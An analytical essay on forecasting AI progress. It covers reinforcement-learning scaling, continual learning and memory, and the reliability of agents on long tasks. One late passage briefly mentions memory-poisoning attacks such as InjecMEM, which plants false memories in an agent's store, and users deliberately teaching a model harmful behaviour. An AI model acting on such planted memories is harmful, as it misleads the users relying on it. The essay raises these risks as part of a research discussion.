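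The reply is that the high cost doesn't last, because smaller models learn to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, developers train models to reason more concisely, and chips improve. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's price per token was higher, but the total cost was still roughly three times lower. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that starts out 100 times too expensive for its users would become affordable in two to three years.

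This is a good answer to the claim that the burden is permanent, but it is less relevant to the frontier, because training a small model on a large one's outputs makes an existing ability cheaper to use without improving it. Epoch AI adds that very small models may never have strong general abilities, and that models trained heavily by imitation seem more brittle than their benchmark scores would lead one to expect.

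Its other objection is that Ord estimated the slope from a few points on company charts, and a better training algorithm could change the result. It cites *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), in which a recipe called ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast per OOM as a common method. Doubling the slope would remove the gap between reinforcement learning and thinking in Ord's calculation. However, those experiments used far less computation than o1 or o3. The paper also fits scores with an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling, and it warns that a method that wins at small scale can lose at large scale, so the advantage may not carry over to the frontier.

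Ord argues that the cheap growth of reinforcement learning was a one-time gain, and that companies will mostly have to get further gains by having models think more on every answer. Some of his critics think the jump to long chains of thought was the one-time gain, and that further gains will come from better training at a similar number of tokens.

Ord has the stronger case in the narrow dispute, since his comparisons of o1, o3 and GPT-5 show modest gains at an equal number of tokens. But his exchange rate between training and thinking applies only where both can reach the same score. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks, including many of METR's, that no amount of thinking would have let them do before. A comparison based on AIME doesn't capture what the training added on those tasks.

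Whether users will pay for longer thinking also depends on how valuable the task is. Somebody with a $20 monthly subscription won't pay 1,000 times more for slightly better answers, but a company might pay that much more if the model finished a month-long project instead of answering a question.

### What developers reported in 2026

The forecast that reinforcement learning would catch up with pretraining has held up reasonably well, as far as outsiders can tell. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed using more computation for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than pretraining the base model took. The largest developers still don't publish comparable figures.

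Reinforcement learning also matches pretraining in cost before it matches it in operations. In estimating the cost of training runs, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text. At the midpoints, an operation in reinforcement learning costs twice as much as one in pretraining, so the two stages cost the same when reinforcement learning has used half as many operations.

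Developers haven't treated this as a reason to stop. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in an industry newsletter that major gains were coming from more reinforcement learning computation and that the laboratories were intent on scaling it further. They may have room to do so. Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could rapidly increase their share of the world's AI computation over the next few years, after which further scaling would require an economic transformation. If so, their computation could grow faster than the world's for some years after parity, though increasing their share is also a one-time gain.

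His earlier worry about a shortage of training problems looks less pressing. SemiAnalysis, which calls reinforcement learning the most important scaling law today, describes a new industry that sells human data and training environments to AI developers. The industry's three largest firms each have annual recurring revenue above $1 billion. Developers can evidently buy more problems, but the improvement is no longer cheap.

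Training curves published by two companies show log-linear gains, with no plateau in the range shown. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that started reinforcement learning without having seen any reasoning traces and improved over thousands of steps. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports "smooth, predictable gains" that carried over to tasks the model had not seen in training. But Ord also assumed log-linear growth, in which each tenfold increase in training produces the same improvement, so predictable gains can still become unaffordable.

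Meta's account fits Ord's argument about tokens less well. Meta's training penalises the model for thinking too long. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with significantly fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again. So reinforcement learning can reduce the number of tokens a model uses as well as increase it. But the final stage still used longer answers, and Meta gives no figures for how many tokens the whole process saved.

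A more informative test comes from Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, because they varied pretraining and reinforcement learning together. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, showed them examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the share of puzzles solved on one attempt fitted

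*R* = *R*_ref + *B*(log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *C*_ref).

Here *C* is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, *C*_ref is a fixed reference amount, *R*_ref is the score at that amount, and *B* is the improvement from each tenfold increase in *C*. Models that predicted human games better before reinforcement learning had a higher *R*_ref. *B* rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of pretraining data, so reinforcement learning improved models pretrained on more data faster. The researchers found the same pattern in a language model with a billion parameters trained on mathematics.

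This is a small version of the experiment that would apply the same post-training to old and new base models, and its result favors the recurring-source view. If the slope depends on the base model, Ord's exchange rate isn't fixed, and a better base model makes reinforcement learning more effective. But the pattern broke down on easy puzzles as strong models neared the maximum score, and the chess models used several OOMs less computation than frontier models.

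It also means that the gains recur only if pretraining keeps improving, and pretraining has had a mixed record. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* recounts that pretraining computation grew a million-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, but only another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI then quietly retired. More efficient pretraining can partly make up for this. Meta says that Muse Spark's pretraining reaches the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computation.

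Shen and colleagues also calculated how best to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to 28% for one of 680 million. If frontier models behaved similarly, developers would keep raising the share, but a developer that already splits its budget equally might have passed the best share. It would be rash to extrapolate that far from chess, however. Developers may also have good reason to spend more on reinforcement learning than the formula suggests, because some skills, such as using a particular tool, are hard to learn from text.

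Extrapolation is uncertain even within a single model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted similar curves to open models and found that how well the curves predicted results later in training depended on the training problems and the subject tested. Their evidence on whether the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve was mixed. Most often, reinforcement learning raised the score on one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. But on a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the one-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

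Reinforcement learning can therefore bring out abilities that the base model very rarely shows, sometimes in subjects outside the training. According to Cheng and colleagues, this happens because training changes how often a model uses each of the strategies it already has, and making a rare but correct strategy more common can widen the range of problems it solves. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from 16 base-model answers to the same question, but the base model may use these strategies too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers.

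Given these results, reasoning training produced a finite gain while it took very little compute, and developers have largely collected that gain. Further scaling may well keep improving models, but scaling that takes about as much compute as pretraining no longer counts as unhobbling. A forecaster should count it as part of growth in computation, using the returns measured for reinforcement learning instead of those for pretraining. Broad measures such as Epoch AI's capability index can't separate the two gains because they combine every source of progress.

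New ways of using computation on each answer would still count as unhobbling, and one has appeared since o1. In 2025 Barnett predicted that developers would train models to work together in groups, much as organisations grow by hiring more people. Muse Spark now has a mode in which several agents reason in parallel, and it scores 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions from many subjects. Meta reports that, for a comparable wait, parallel agents do better than a single agent thinking for longer. Because this comparison holds waiting time fixed rather than computation, it doesn't show whether parallel agents improve results more per token than longer thinking does, or only use the same tokens faster.

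## Are memory and continual learning the next handicaps to be removed?

Developers have yet to remove two of the five handicaps on Aschenbrenner's 2024 list. Models have no lasting memory of their work, and they don't adapt to a particular user or employer. Many researchers now attribute both to the lack of continual learning, the ability to learn lasting skills and knowledge from experience after release. They disagree about whether this is an ordinary handicap, which a cheap method could remove, or a limit of how developers build models.

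### Why a deployed model forgets

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that store what it knows, and developers freeze them before release. After that, the model can learn only from its context window, the text it can take in at once. It does this fairly well. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote essays with a model, its first suggestions were bad, but they became good after he rewrote a paragraph himself. The improvement was lost when the session ended, because no process turns what a model learns in context into changes to its weights.

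The memory features of chatbots don't change this. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, explains that Claude saves information from past chats in a separate database and can look it up later. The article compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

"Memory" covers several abilities, and a method can supply one without the others. A model may need to store facts, such as a client's address, or keep track of a long task, including which approaches have failed and why it made each decision. It may also need to get better with practice, as Patel's video editors did by noticing what his audience liked. A written note is nearly ideal for an address and often good enough for a decision, but Patel doubts that notes can convey skill. He argues that nobody would learn the saxophone from a teacher who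 sent each student away at the first mistake and gave the next one written instructions about what went wrong.

The analogy probably exaggerates the problem. A beginner has no skill for the notes to refine, but a model that already edits well may only need to be told what a particular audience likes.

### Longer context

The simplest remedy is to keep everything in the context window. For each token there, a model stores intermediate results, called the key-value cache, and reads them whenever it writes a new token. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel estimated that each token adds 320 kilobytes to this cache in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model's 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, were trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 0.075 bits per token. A token in context takes up about 35 million times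 as much memory as a training token does in the weights.

The table applies the 320-kilobyte figure to a job, using Aschenbrenner's conversion of working time into tokens and Patel's estimate that an hour of video takes about a million tokens.

| Record kept in context | Tokens | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| A week of thinking | 240,000 | 77 GB |
| Six months of thinking | 6.2 million | 2 TB |
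| A week of watching a screen | 40 million | 13 TB |
| Six months of watching a screen | 1 billion | 330 TB |

The cache for six months of thinking would need about 14 times as much memory as the model's weights, which take up 140 GB, and each user would need a separate cache. Newer designs store the cache more compactly. A hundredfold saving would cut six months of thinking to 20 GB, which is manageable, but six months of video would still need over 3 TB. Long context therefore looks much more promising for work done in text than for work that involves watching something.

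Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for longer context in a February 2026 interview with Patel (*Dario Amodei*). He said that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning and that nothing prevents longer windows from working. He described training models on longer contexts and storing the cache during use as engineering problems. Patel objected that windows had stayed in roughly the same range for two years after GPT-4 Turbo reached 128,000 tokens, and that users notice models getting worse when the window is very full.

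Patel understates how much context windows have grown, since several companies now offer one to two million tokens. But his complaint about quality applies to these longer windows too. Amodei suggested that models may get worse when companies serve them with longer contexts than they used in training. If so, fixing the problem would be expensive, because every training example would have to be long too.

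Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would instead prefer a more efficient context window that stores only the important things, as the brain does (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*).

### Summaries and notes

Coding agents already do a crude version of this. When the context window fills up, they summarize the session and continue from the summary. Condensing earlier work helped raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the small games of ARC-AGI-3, but it lowered scores on ProgramBench, where agents write whole programs.

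Repetition makes the losses worse. Patel says Claude Code summarises every half hour. If a detail had a 95% chance of surviving each summary (an invented figure), it would have a 60% chance of remaining after five hours (0.95^10) and less than a 2% chance after a 40-hour week (0.95^80). A good agent would protect the details that matter most, but it can only protect those whose importance it recognises at the time. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that the two of them had worked hard to find, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

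Notes stored outside the context window don't have to be repeatedly compressed. In retrieval-augmented generation, which Meta researchers introduced in 2020, software searches an external collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the context. Web search in ChatGPT works this way. Retrieval works well for facts, as long as the model searches when it should.

For programmers, the code itself serves as notes. Amodei said that Claude Code's lack of a year's experience at the company isn't high on the list of people's complaints about it. A human programmer might need six months to understand a large body of code, but the model reads it into context and starts work.

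Agents can also write notes for themselves. An early system, ExpeL, extracted lessons from completed tasks and reused them on later ones, and *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) deals more generally with adaptation outside a model's weights. But the agent might write down the wrong lessons. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues' *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs* and a study by Dong and colleagues of failures caused by agents' stored skills. A faulty note can do more damage than a forgotten one, since the agent will keep applying it to similar tasks.

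### Updating the weights

Patel argues that people learn by compressing experience into intuitions, not by keeping a transcript of their working lives. For a model, the equivalent is to change the weights after release. But new learning tends to overwrite old learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first observed it in tiny models over 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that it is worse in larger language models.

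A model with a single weight *w* shows why training on a new task can harm performance on an old one. Suppose its error is (*w* − 1)² on the old task and (*w* − 3)² on the new one. Training on the old task sets *w* to 1. Further training on the new task alone moves *w* to 3, which raises the error on the old task from 0 to 4, because this second round minimizes only the new task's error. Training on both together gives *w* = 2 and an error of 1 on each. A model with a separate weight for each task could do both perfectly, but in a real network most weights serve many abilities.

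Developers have workarounds based on each of these ideas. They can mix old data with the new, which protects old abilities but requires more training. Or they can freeze the original weights and add new ones, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a matrix of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers, LoRA keeps the matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, for example 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, which have only 65,536 numbers in total. Such an add-on takes about as much storage as a short phone video, so a company could keep one for every customer. LoRA works for small changes but not for large new skills.

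A harder problem is that models learn slowly through weight updates. Cursor updates its Tab model while people use it, but the model learns only which suggested edits users accept, and it does so from over 400 million requests a day. A human apprentice could learn plenty from one person's working week, but that week would provide far too few examples for this kind of training. Patel concludes that developers face a trade-off between learning in context, which needs few examples but a lot of memory, and learning in the weights, which needs little memory but a vast number of examples.

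A method called on-policy self-distillation tries to get the benefits of both. After a long session, the same model plays two roles. The teacher has the whole session in its context, and the student doesn't. The student attempts a task, and at each token developers compare the probability *q* that the student gave it with the probability *p* that the teacher gives it. They then adjust the student's weights to reduce

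*D* = average over the student's tokens of (log *q* − log *p*).

Suppose a user has spent a week telling the model to cut long anecdotes. At the next anecdote, the teacher might give an 80% probability to cutting it and the student 30%. Training raises the student's probability and barely changes its behaviour where the two already agree. Because the update is small and targeted, it should limit forgetting. Unlike reasoning training, this method also doesn't require a checkable answer.

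The idea is attractive, but Patel argues for it without measurements. The student can also learn only what the teacher learned in context. If a week of corrections gave the teacher a wrong idea of what the user wants, distillation would make that mistake permanent. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raised the more basic doubt that examples in context may only remind a model of ideas from its training. Its evidence was that models couldn't handle ARC-AGI puzzles, which they now largely can, so this doubt is weaker than in August 2025.

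Patel more speculatively proposes that a model could practise in simulations it builds itself, which he calls dreaming. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, would probably beat a human novice at an Atari game after two hours of play each, because it plays dozens of simulated games for every real move. Simulating an office is much harder, though, and the model would need to do it accurately enough for the practice to be useful.

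### Architectures built to keep learning

Google has published designs that learn during use. Titans, from December 2024, runs a small memory module alongside a frozen main model. The module updates its own weights whenever an input is surprising, so it keeps a record of earlier inputs without storing every token.

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) describe a model as a set of learning processes inside one another, each with its own stream of information. Some parts update quickly to take in new material, while others change slowly to preserve what the model already knows. HOPE, a model built on this principle, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, including tests of continual learning and long-context reasoning.

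HOPE had between 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth of the estimated size of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so its results are little evidence about frontier models. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who co-wrote a textbook on lifelong learning, told the newsletter Transformer that the idea was not new and the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. According to the newsletter, Google showed that HOPE was better at keeping old knowledge but did not test whether it could acquire new skills in realistic settings. When an investor asked Behrouz whether his results might be enough to solve continual learning, he said it was possible but he doubted it.

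A model that changes itself also has to remain stable. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the method to images, limits the size of each update and proves that this makes the updates "non-expansive". This means that when two copies of the model with slightly different internal states receive the same input, the difference between those states can't grow. The proof doesn't show, however, that the model learns the right thing.

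Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident that forgetting can be solved. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) reports his view that it is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. Sutton and Javed have a company built on this approach, so they have a commercial interest in its success. Sutton is also among the harshest critics of language models, which he thinks represent about a quarter of intelligence.

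### Testing whether anything was learned

Most AI benchmarks start every task from scratch, so they don't penalise a model for forgetting. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* observes that current models do everything as if they were in their first hour on the job. A benchmark for continual learning has to give an agent related tasks in sequence and check whether the earlier ones helped with the later ones.

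A rising score over a series of problems doesn't prove that an agent is learning from experience, because the later problems may be easier. One control is to give the twentieth problem to a fresh copy of the agent that hasn't seen the first nineteen. If the experienced agent solves 60% of such problems and the fresh copy solves 50%, experience added ten percentage points. A second control is to check that the agent can still solve the first problem.

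Researchers have built many such sequences since 2025. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), SWE-Bench-CL arranges software problems from the same repository in order, and FutureSim has agents forecast world events as they read news in the order it appeared. Continual Learning Bench has tasks ranging from database queries to epidemic forecasting. The paper applies the same approach to AI research by having agents run a series of machine-learning experiments. It measures the effect of what they retain on where they start, how they explore and their final result.

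These benchmarks mostly date from 2026 and could eventually settle much of the dispute. If an agent with good notes learned as fast as one with updated weights, long context and notes would look sufficient. But the tasks lean towards programming and forecasting, which leave a written record, so they might favour notes more than an ordinary office job would.

### Does it cap what AI is worth?

Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning, more than slow-moving managers, was keeping large companies from reorganising their work around AI. He found models mediocre at simple tasks such as choosing clips from a transcript, and he couldn't help them improve as he could an employee. He thought that if AI progress had stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

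In February 2026, Amodei thought AI may not need continual learning. Pretraining and reinforcement learning already give a model broader knowledge than any person has, and learning in context is like a weaker, shorter version of learning on the job. He thought this combination might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and that if gaps remained, AI would still be worth trillions of dollars a year. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two. His colleague Sholto Douglas had predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that scaling current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

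Amodei argues that the success of coding agents shows a model can do without six months of experience. Patel replies that programming is unusual because the code records most of what a newcomer has to learn. Amodei answers that this concedes the point, since the model then got everything it needed from its context. Both arguments are right about programming, and the remaining dispute is over how many other jobs have such a complete record. A video editor's sense of what an audience likes mostly isn't written down, though Amodei expects a model to reconstruct much of it from past edits, online comments and questions to staff.

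In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also asks why developers pay for training environments that teach models to use Excel or a web browser if those models will soon learn on the job. Amodei replies that the environments are meant to teach general ability. GPT-1 generalised poorly after training on a narrow collection of fiction, and GPT-2 began to generalise after training on a broad sample of the internet. He expects reinforcement learning on varied tasks to generalise in the same way.

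This answer is reasonable for Excel but less convincing for skills specific to a single workplace. Patel gives the example of a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell). An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argued that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for every such task.

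Replies to Patel's June essay disputed how deep the gap was more than whether it existed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that people learn at work mainly by noticing what went well and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. He said current models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but that these are differences of degree and are shrinking. He added that for most useful tasks, something other than learning was holding models back. Another commenter, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, agreed with most of Patel's essay but put even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research before then.

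Patel's view has moved towards theirs. In 2025 he saw no obvious way to fit continual learning into current models. By 2026 he was describing how it might work at the end of 2027. An AI would work alongside a user for a week and, if the user approved, distil what it had learned into its weights. He still thinks continual learning is necessary, partly because a lab uses 30–50% of its computation to run models for users, and none of that experience improves the model.

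Coding agents have become useful without continual learning, which is evidence against the strong claim that its absence caps the value of AI. It is more plausible that the handicap matters most in work that leaves little written record and can't be repeated. An election or court case can't be rerun the way a programming problem can be tried a thousand times in parallel, so a model has to learn a lot from very few examples.

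### Would solving it count as unhobbling?

Whether memory is an ordinary handicap depends on which method works. It is one if longer context windows and better notes are enough. It would also be one if self-distillation works, perhaps more clearly than with any other method, because the teacher is the same model with the session still in its context. That model can already do the task, and a modest amount of training makes the ability last.

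A new architecture would probably require pretraining a new model, because developers can't add fast and slow layers to a finished one the way they add a tool. Aschenbrenner's wording in Situational Awareness leaves unclear whether this would count as unhobbling, since he called unhobbling "paradigm-expanding" progress but attributed it to simple algorithmic improvements. If unhobbling must take little computation compared with training a bigger model, a full-scale Nested Learning system would count as a new kind of base model instead. Dreaming would also fail that test if, as Patel expects, it consumes huge amounts of computation. He describes it as a fourth thing to scale, alongside pretraining, reinforcement learning and thinking time.

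A solution that took few resources would support the recurring-source view less directly than it may seem, because memory was already on the 2024 list and removing the handicap would use up a known gain. But that gain has probably grown since then. Patel argues that reinforcement learning has only recently made agents competent enough to do real work and learn from it, much as pretraining had earlier made models good enough for reinforcement learning. The refill model allows for this, because the stock can grow in value without any new items on the list.

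Continual learning could also become a recurring source of progress, since a model would keep improving for as long as people used it. Patel expects diminishing returns, with the first thousand copies of an AI consultant each learning a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth perhaps nothing new. If every tenfold increase in the number of copies brought the same improvement, going from 1,000 copies to a million would add as much as going from one to 1,000. Forecasters should count gains from this additional scaling curve separately from the one-time gain of removing the handicap.

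### Interference and other new problems

Removing this handicap would very likely expose others. The most discussed benefit of continual learning is that copies of a model could learn different jobs and then pool what they know. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* doubts that this would work, because copies that learned accountancy and therapy would have changed their weights in different directions. In the one-weight example, if one copy has moved *w* to 3, the other may have moved it to −1, and averaging them gives 1, the starting point, so both lessons are lost. Patel reports a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge that might avoid this. Specialised copies would keep working separately while a central model learned from all of them in batches. The accounting copy would also have learned confidential details about its clients, and developers would need some way to keep these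 out of the pooled knowledge.

Letting users affect the weights or notes creates other problems. Malicious users could teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones might make it forget its original training. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) cites InjecMEM, an attack that plants false memories in an agent's store. Liu warns that when several learning systems run in parallel, it is hard to tell which one made a mistake. Computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid if the model keeps changing afterwards.

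Confidentiality and safety testing are obstacles to deploying a system that learns, but they are not handicaps, because solving them would not bring out any hidden ability. Interference between skills is a better candidate, because an efficient method of merging copies would make all of them more capable at once. The problem hardly arises while every copy has the same frozen weights, so it is the kind of new handicap we would expect if unhobbling is a recurring source of progress. Nobody can say how much removing it would help until copies start to learn different things.

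Patel expects the pattern to continue. He predicts that by 2030 developers will have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but that he will be saying AI still needs "X, Y, and Z". His prediction is hard to refute because he doesn't name the missing capabilities. Hassabis was more specific at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, which Sharma reported in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. He listed consistency and long-term planning as gaps separate from continual learning. Today's systems can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, he said, and still make mistakes in elementary mathematics if someone words the question in a certain way. A model that remembered all its past errors could still make new ones of this kind.

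## Does long-horizon reliability remain a bottleneck as tasks lengthen?

Unreliability is the handicap most likely to return after developers have dealt with it, because a longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes a task of *N* steps with probability *p*^*N*. At 99.9% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 37%.

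| Errors per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When a task is ten times longer, an agent needs an error rate about ten times lower to complete it as reliably. An agent that is reliable enough for an afternoon's work is therefore unreliable on a month's work.

The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) solves the formula for *H*, the length of task that an agent completes with success rate *s*, which gives *H* = ln *s* / ln *p*. At a success rate of 50%, an agent that gets 99% of steps right can complete tasks of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete tasks of 693. A single-step benchmark would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, which could make progress look nearly over even though the agent can handle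 tasks ten times longer.

METR measures task length in human working time instead of steps. Ord (2025) showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's early data roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person. Each agent then has a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The model also predicts that the 50% horizon is about 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8) and about 70 times the 99% horizon.

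On this model, doubling the 50% horizon means halving the error rate. The horizon trend already measures how fast reliability is improving, so unreliability isn't a separate obstacle that will eventually stop the trend. Reaching 99% success on a task takes about six more doublings than reaching 50%, or about two years if horizons double every four months.

### Mistakes an agent can repair

The simple model treats every mistake as fatal, but people make many mistakes during a month-long project and still finish it because they notice and fix them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) includes this kind of recovery in its model. At each step, an agent introduces an error with probability *q*. While the error remains, at each step the agent repairs it with probability *r* or the error ruins the task with probability *b*. The share of errors that become fatal is then *b*/(*b* + *r*).

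If *q* and *b* are both 1%, an agent that never repairs anything will almost never complete 1,000 steps, because every error is eventually fatal. If *r* is 9%, only one error in ten is fatal, so the effective failure rate is 0.1% per step and the agent completes 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. A modest ability to check its own work therefore cuts the agent's failure rate tenfold. Another tenfold cut would require an *r* of 99%, which means repairing almost every error at the next step. So teaching an agent to repair its errors could be a large unhobbling gain, but it would be hard to repeat, and further progress would have to come mostly from making fewer errors.

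Agents still seem to have much to gain from becoming more reliable over long tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 2,518 agent runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it.

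Both findings are observational, and task difficulty could explain part of them, since agents make more errors on hard tasks and are also less able to recover. But if errors do make later errors more likely, the simple model overestimates success on long tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* also finds that larger open models make fewer errors per step, but the correlation with the logarithm of model size is only 0.36. Size therefore accounts for about 13% of the variation, so other methods could also matter.

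*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls the assumption that errors are independent a "useful null model" but not a confirmed law. It finds that runs tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

### Hard tasks or unlucky runs?

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. METR's data fall between these two cases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

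The same pattern holds across METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that if runs were independent and human time determined the chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Much of what looks like unreliability is therefore an agent consistently failing particular tasks. Fixing slips won't help much on those tasks if the agent lacks a skill they require.

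Differences in difficulty also make failure rates hard to interpret. Suppose half the tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 50% risk. The average success rate is 74.5% on one-hour tasks and 45% on ten-hour tasks, where nearly all the successes come from the easy half. Extending the one-hour average at a constant rate would predict only 5% on ten-hour tasks, so a reader could mistake the 45% for evidence that agents become more dependable as they go on.

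Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve in which success on a task of length *t* has probability exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*κ*). The failure rate is constant if *κ* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *κ* is below 1. He found *κ* below 1 for every model. More capable models had a lower overall failure rate, but *κ* showed no relation to model size. For people, *κ* was about 0.37, well below the models' values, so people who get through the early part of a task seem less likely to fail later. Ord accepted this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew his constant-rate hypothesis.

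He may have withdrawn it too readily. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like Hamilton's can arise even if the failure rate is constant, or rising, within every task. Repeated runs can distinguish these cases. If the failure rate is constant within a task, succeeding twice in a row is as hard as succeeding once on a task twice as long. The horizon for two successes should then be half the ordinary horizon, and the horizon for four successes a quarter of it. It should shrink more if the failure rate falls during a task, and less if the rate rises. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the ordinary horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the horizon for four successes.

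Zhao's own estimates also suggest a rising failure rate for the five best models in METR's older data. For the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times, and it disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed on. Another possibility is that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to run agents on the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include. For now, the claim that agents become steadier during long tasks has little support.

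### The gap between 50% and 80% horizons

METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve. If agents failed at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but the measured ratios are larger.

| Model | METR's task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Older | 59 min | 15 min | About 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | Almost 11 |
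| Claude Mythos Preview | Current | At least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | At least 5 |

Opus 4.5 completed half of the tasks that take a person almost five hours (its 50% horizon), but its success rate reached 80% only on tasks of about half an hour (its 80% horizon). Hamilton's curve predicts a ratio of about 6.6 between the two horizons if *κ* is 0.6, a typical value for the models, so it fits Opus 4.5 better than a constant rate does. Ord had expected the model's results to show a *κ* closer to that of people, which would have explained why its 50% horizon was strong and its 80% horizon ordinary. The estimate was instead close to the other models', which puzzled him, and he thought noise might be responsible.

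Reliability did not necessarily get worse between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, then improve with Mythos Preview. METR tested Mythos Preview on a different set of tasks, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. The 16-hour figure for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is also a minimum. If the true horizon were 33 hours, the model's ratio would be the same as Opus 4.5's.

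The ratios for individual models may also be mostly noise. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original method, which fits a separate slope for each model, with one that gives every model the same slope. The shared slope makes the ratio of the two horizons identical for all models, yet it predicted results on unseen tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. They also found that, for tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, human time is a weak predictor of difficulty for AI. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls in that range, so a small change in its success rate could have changed the horizon by a lot.

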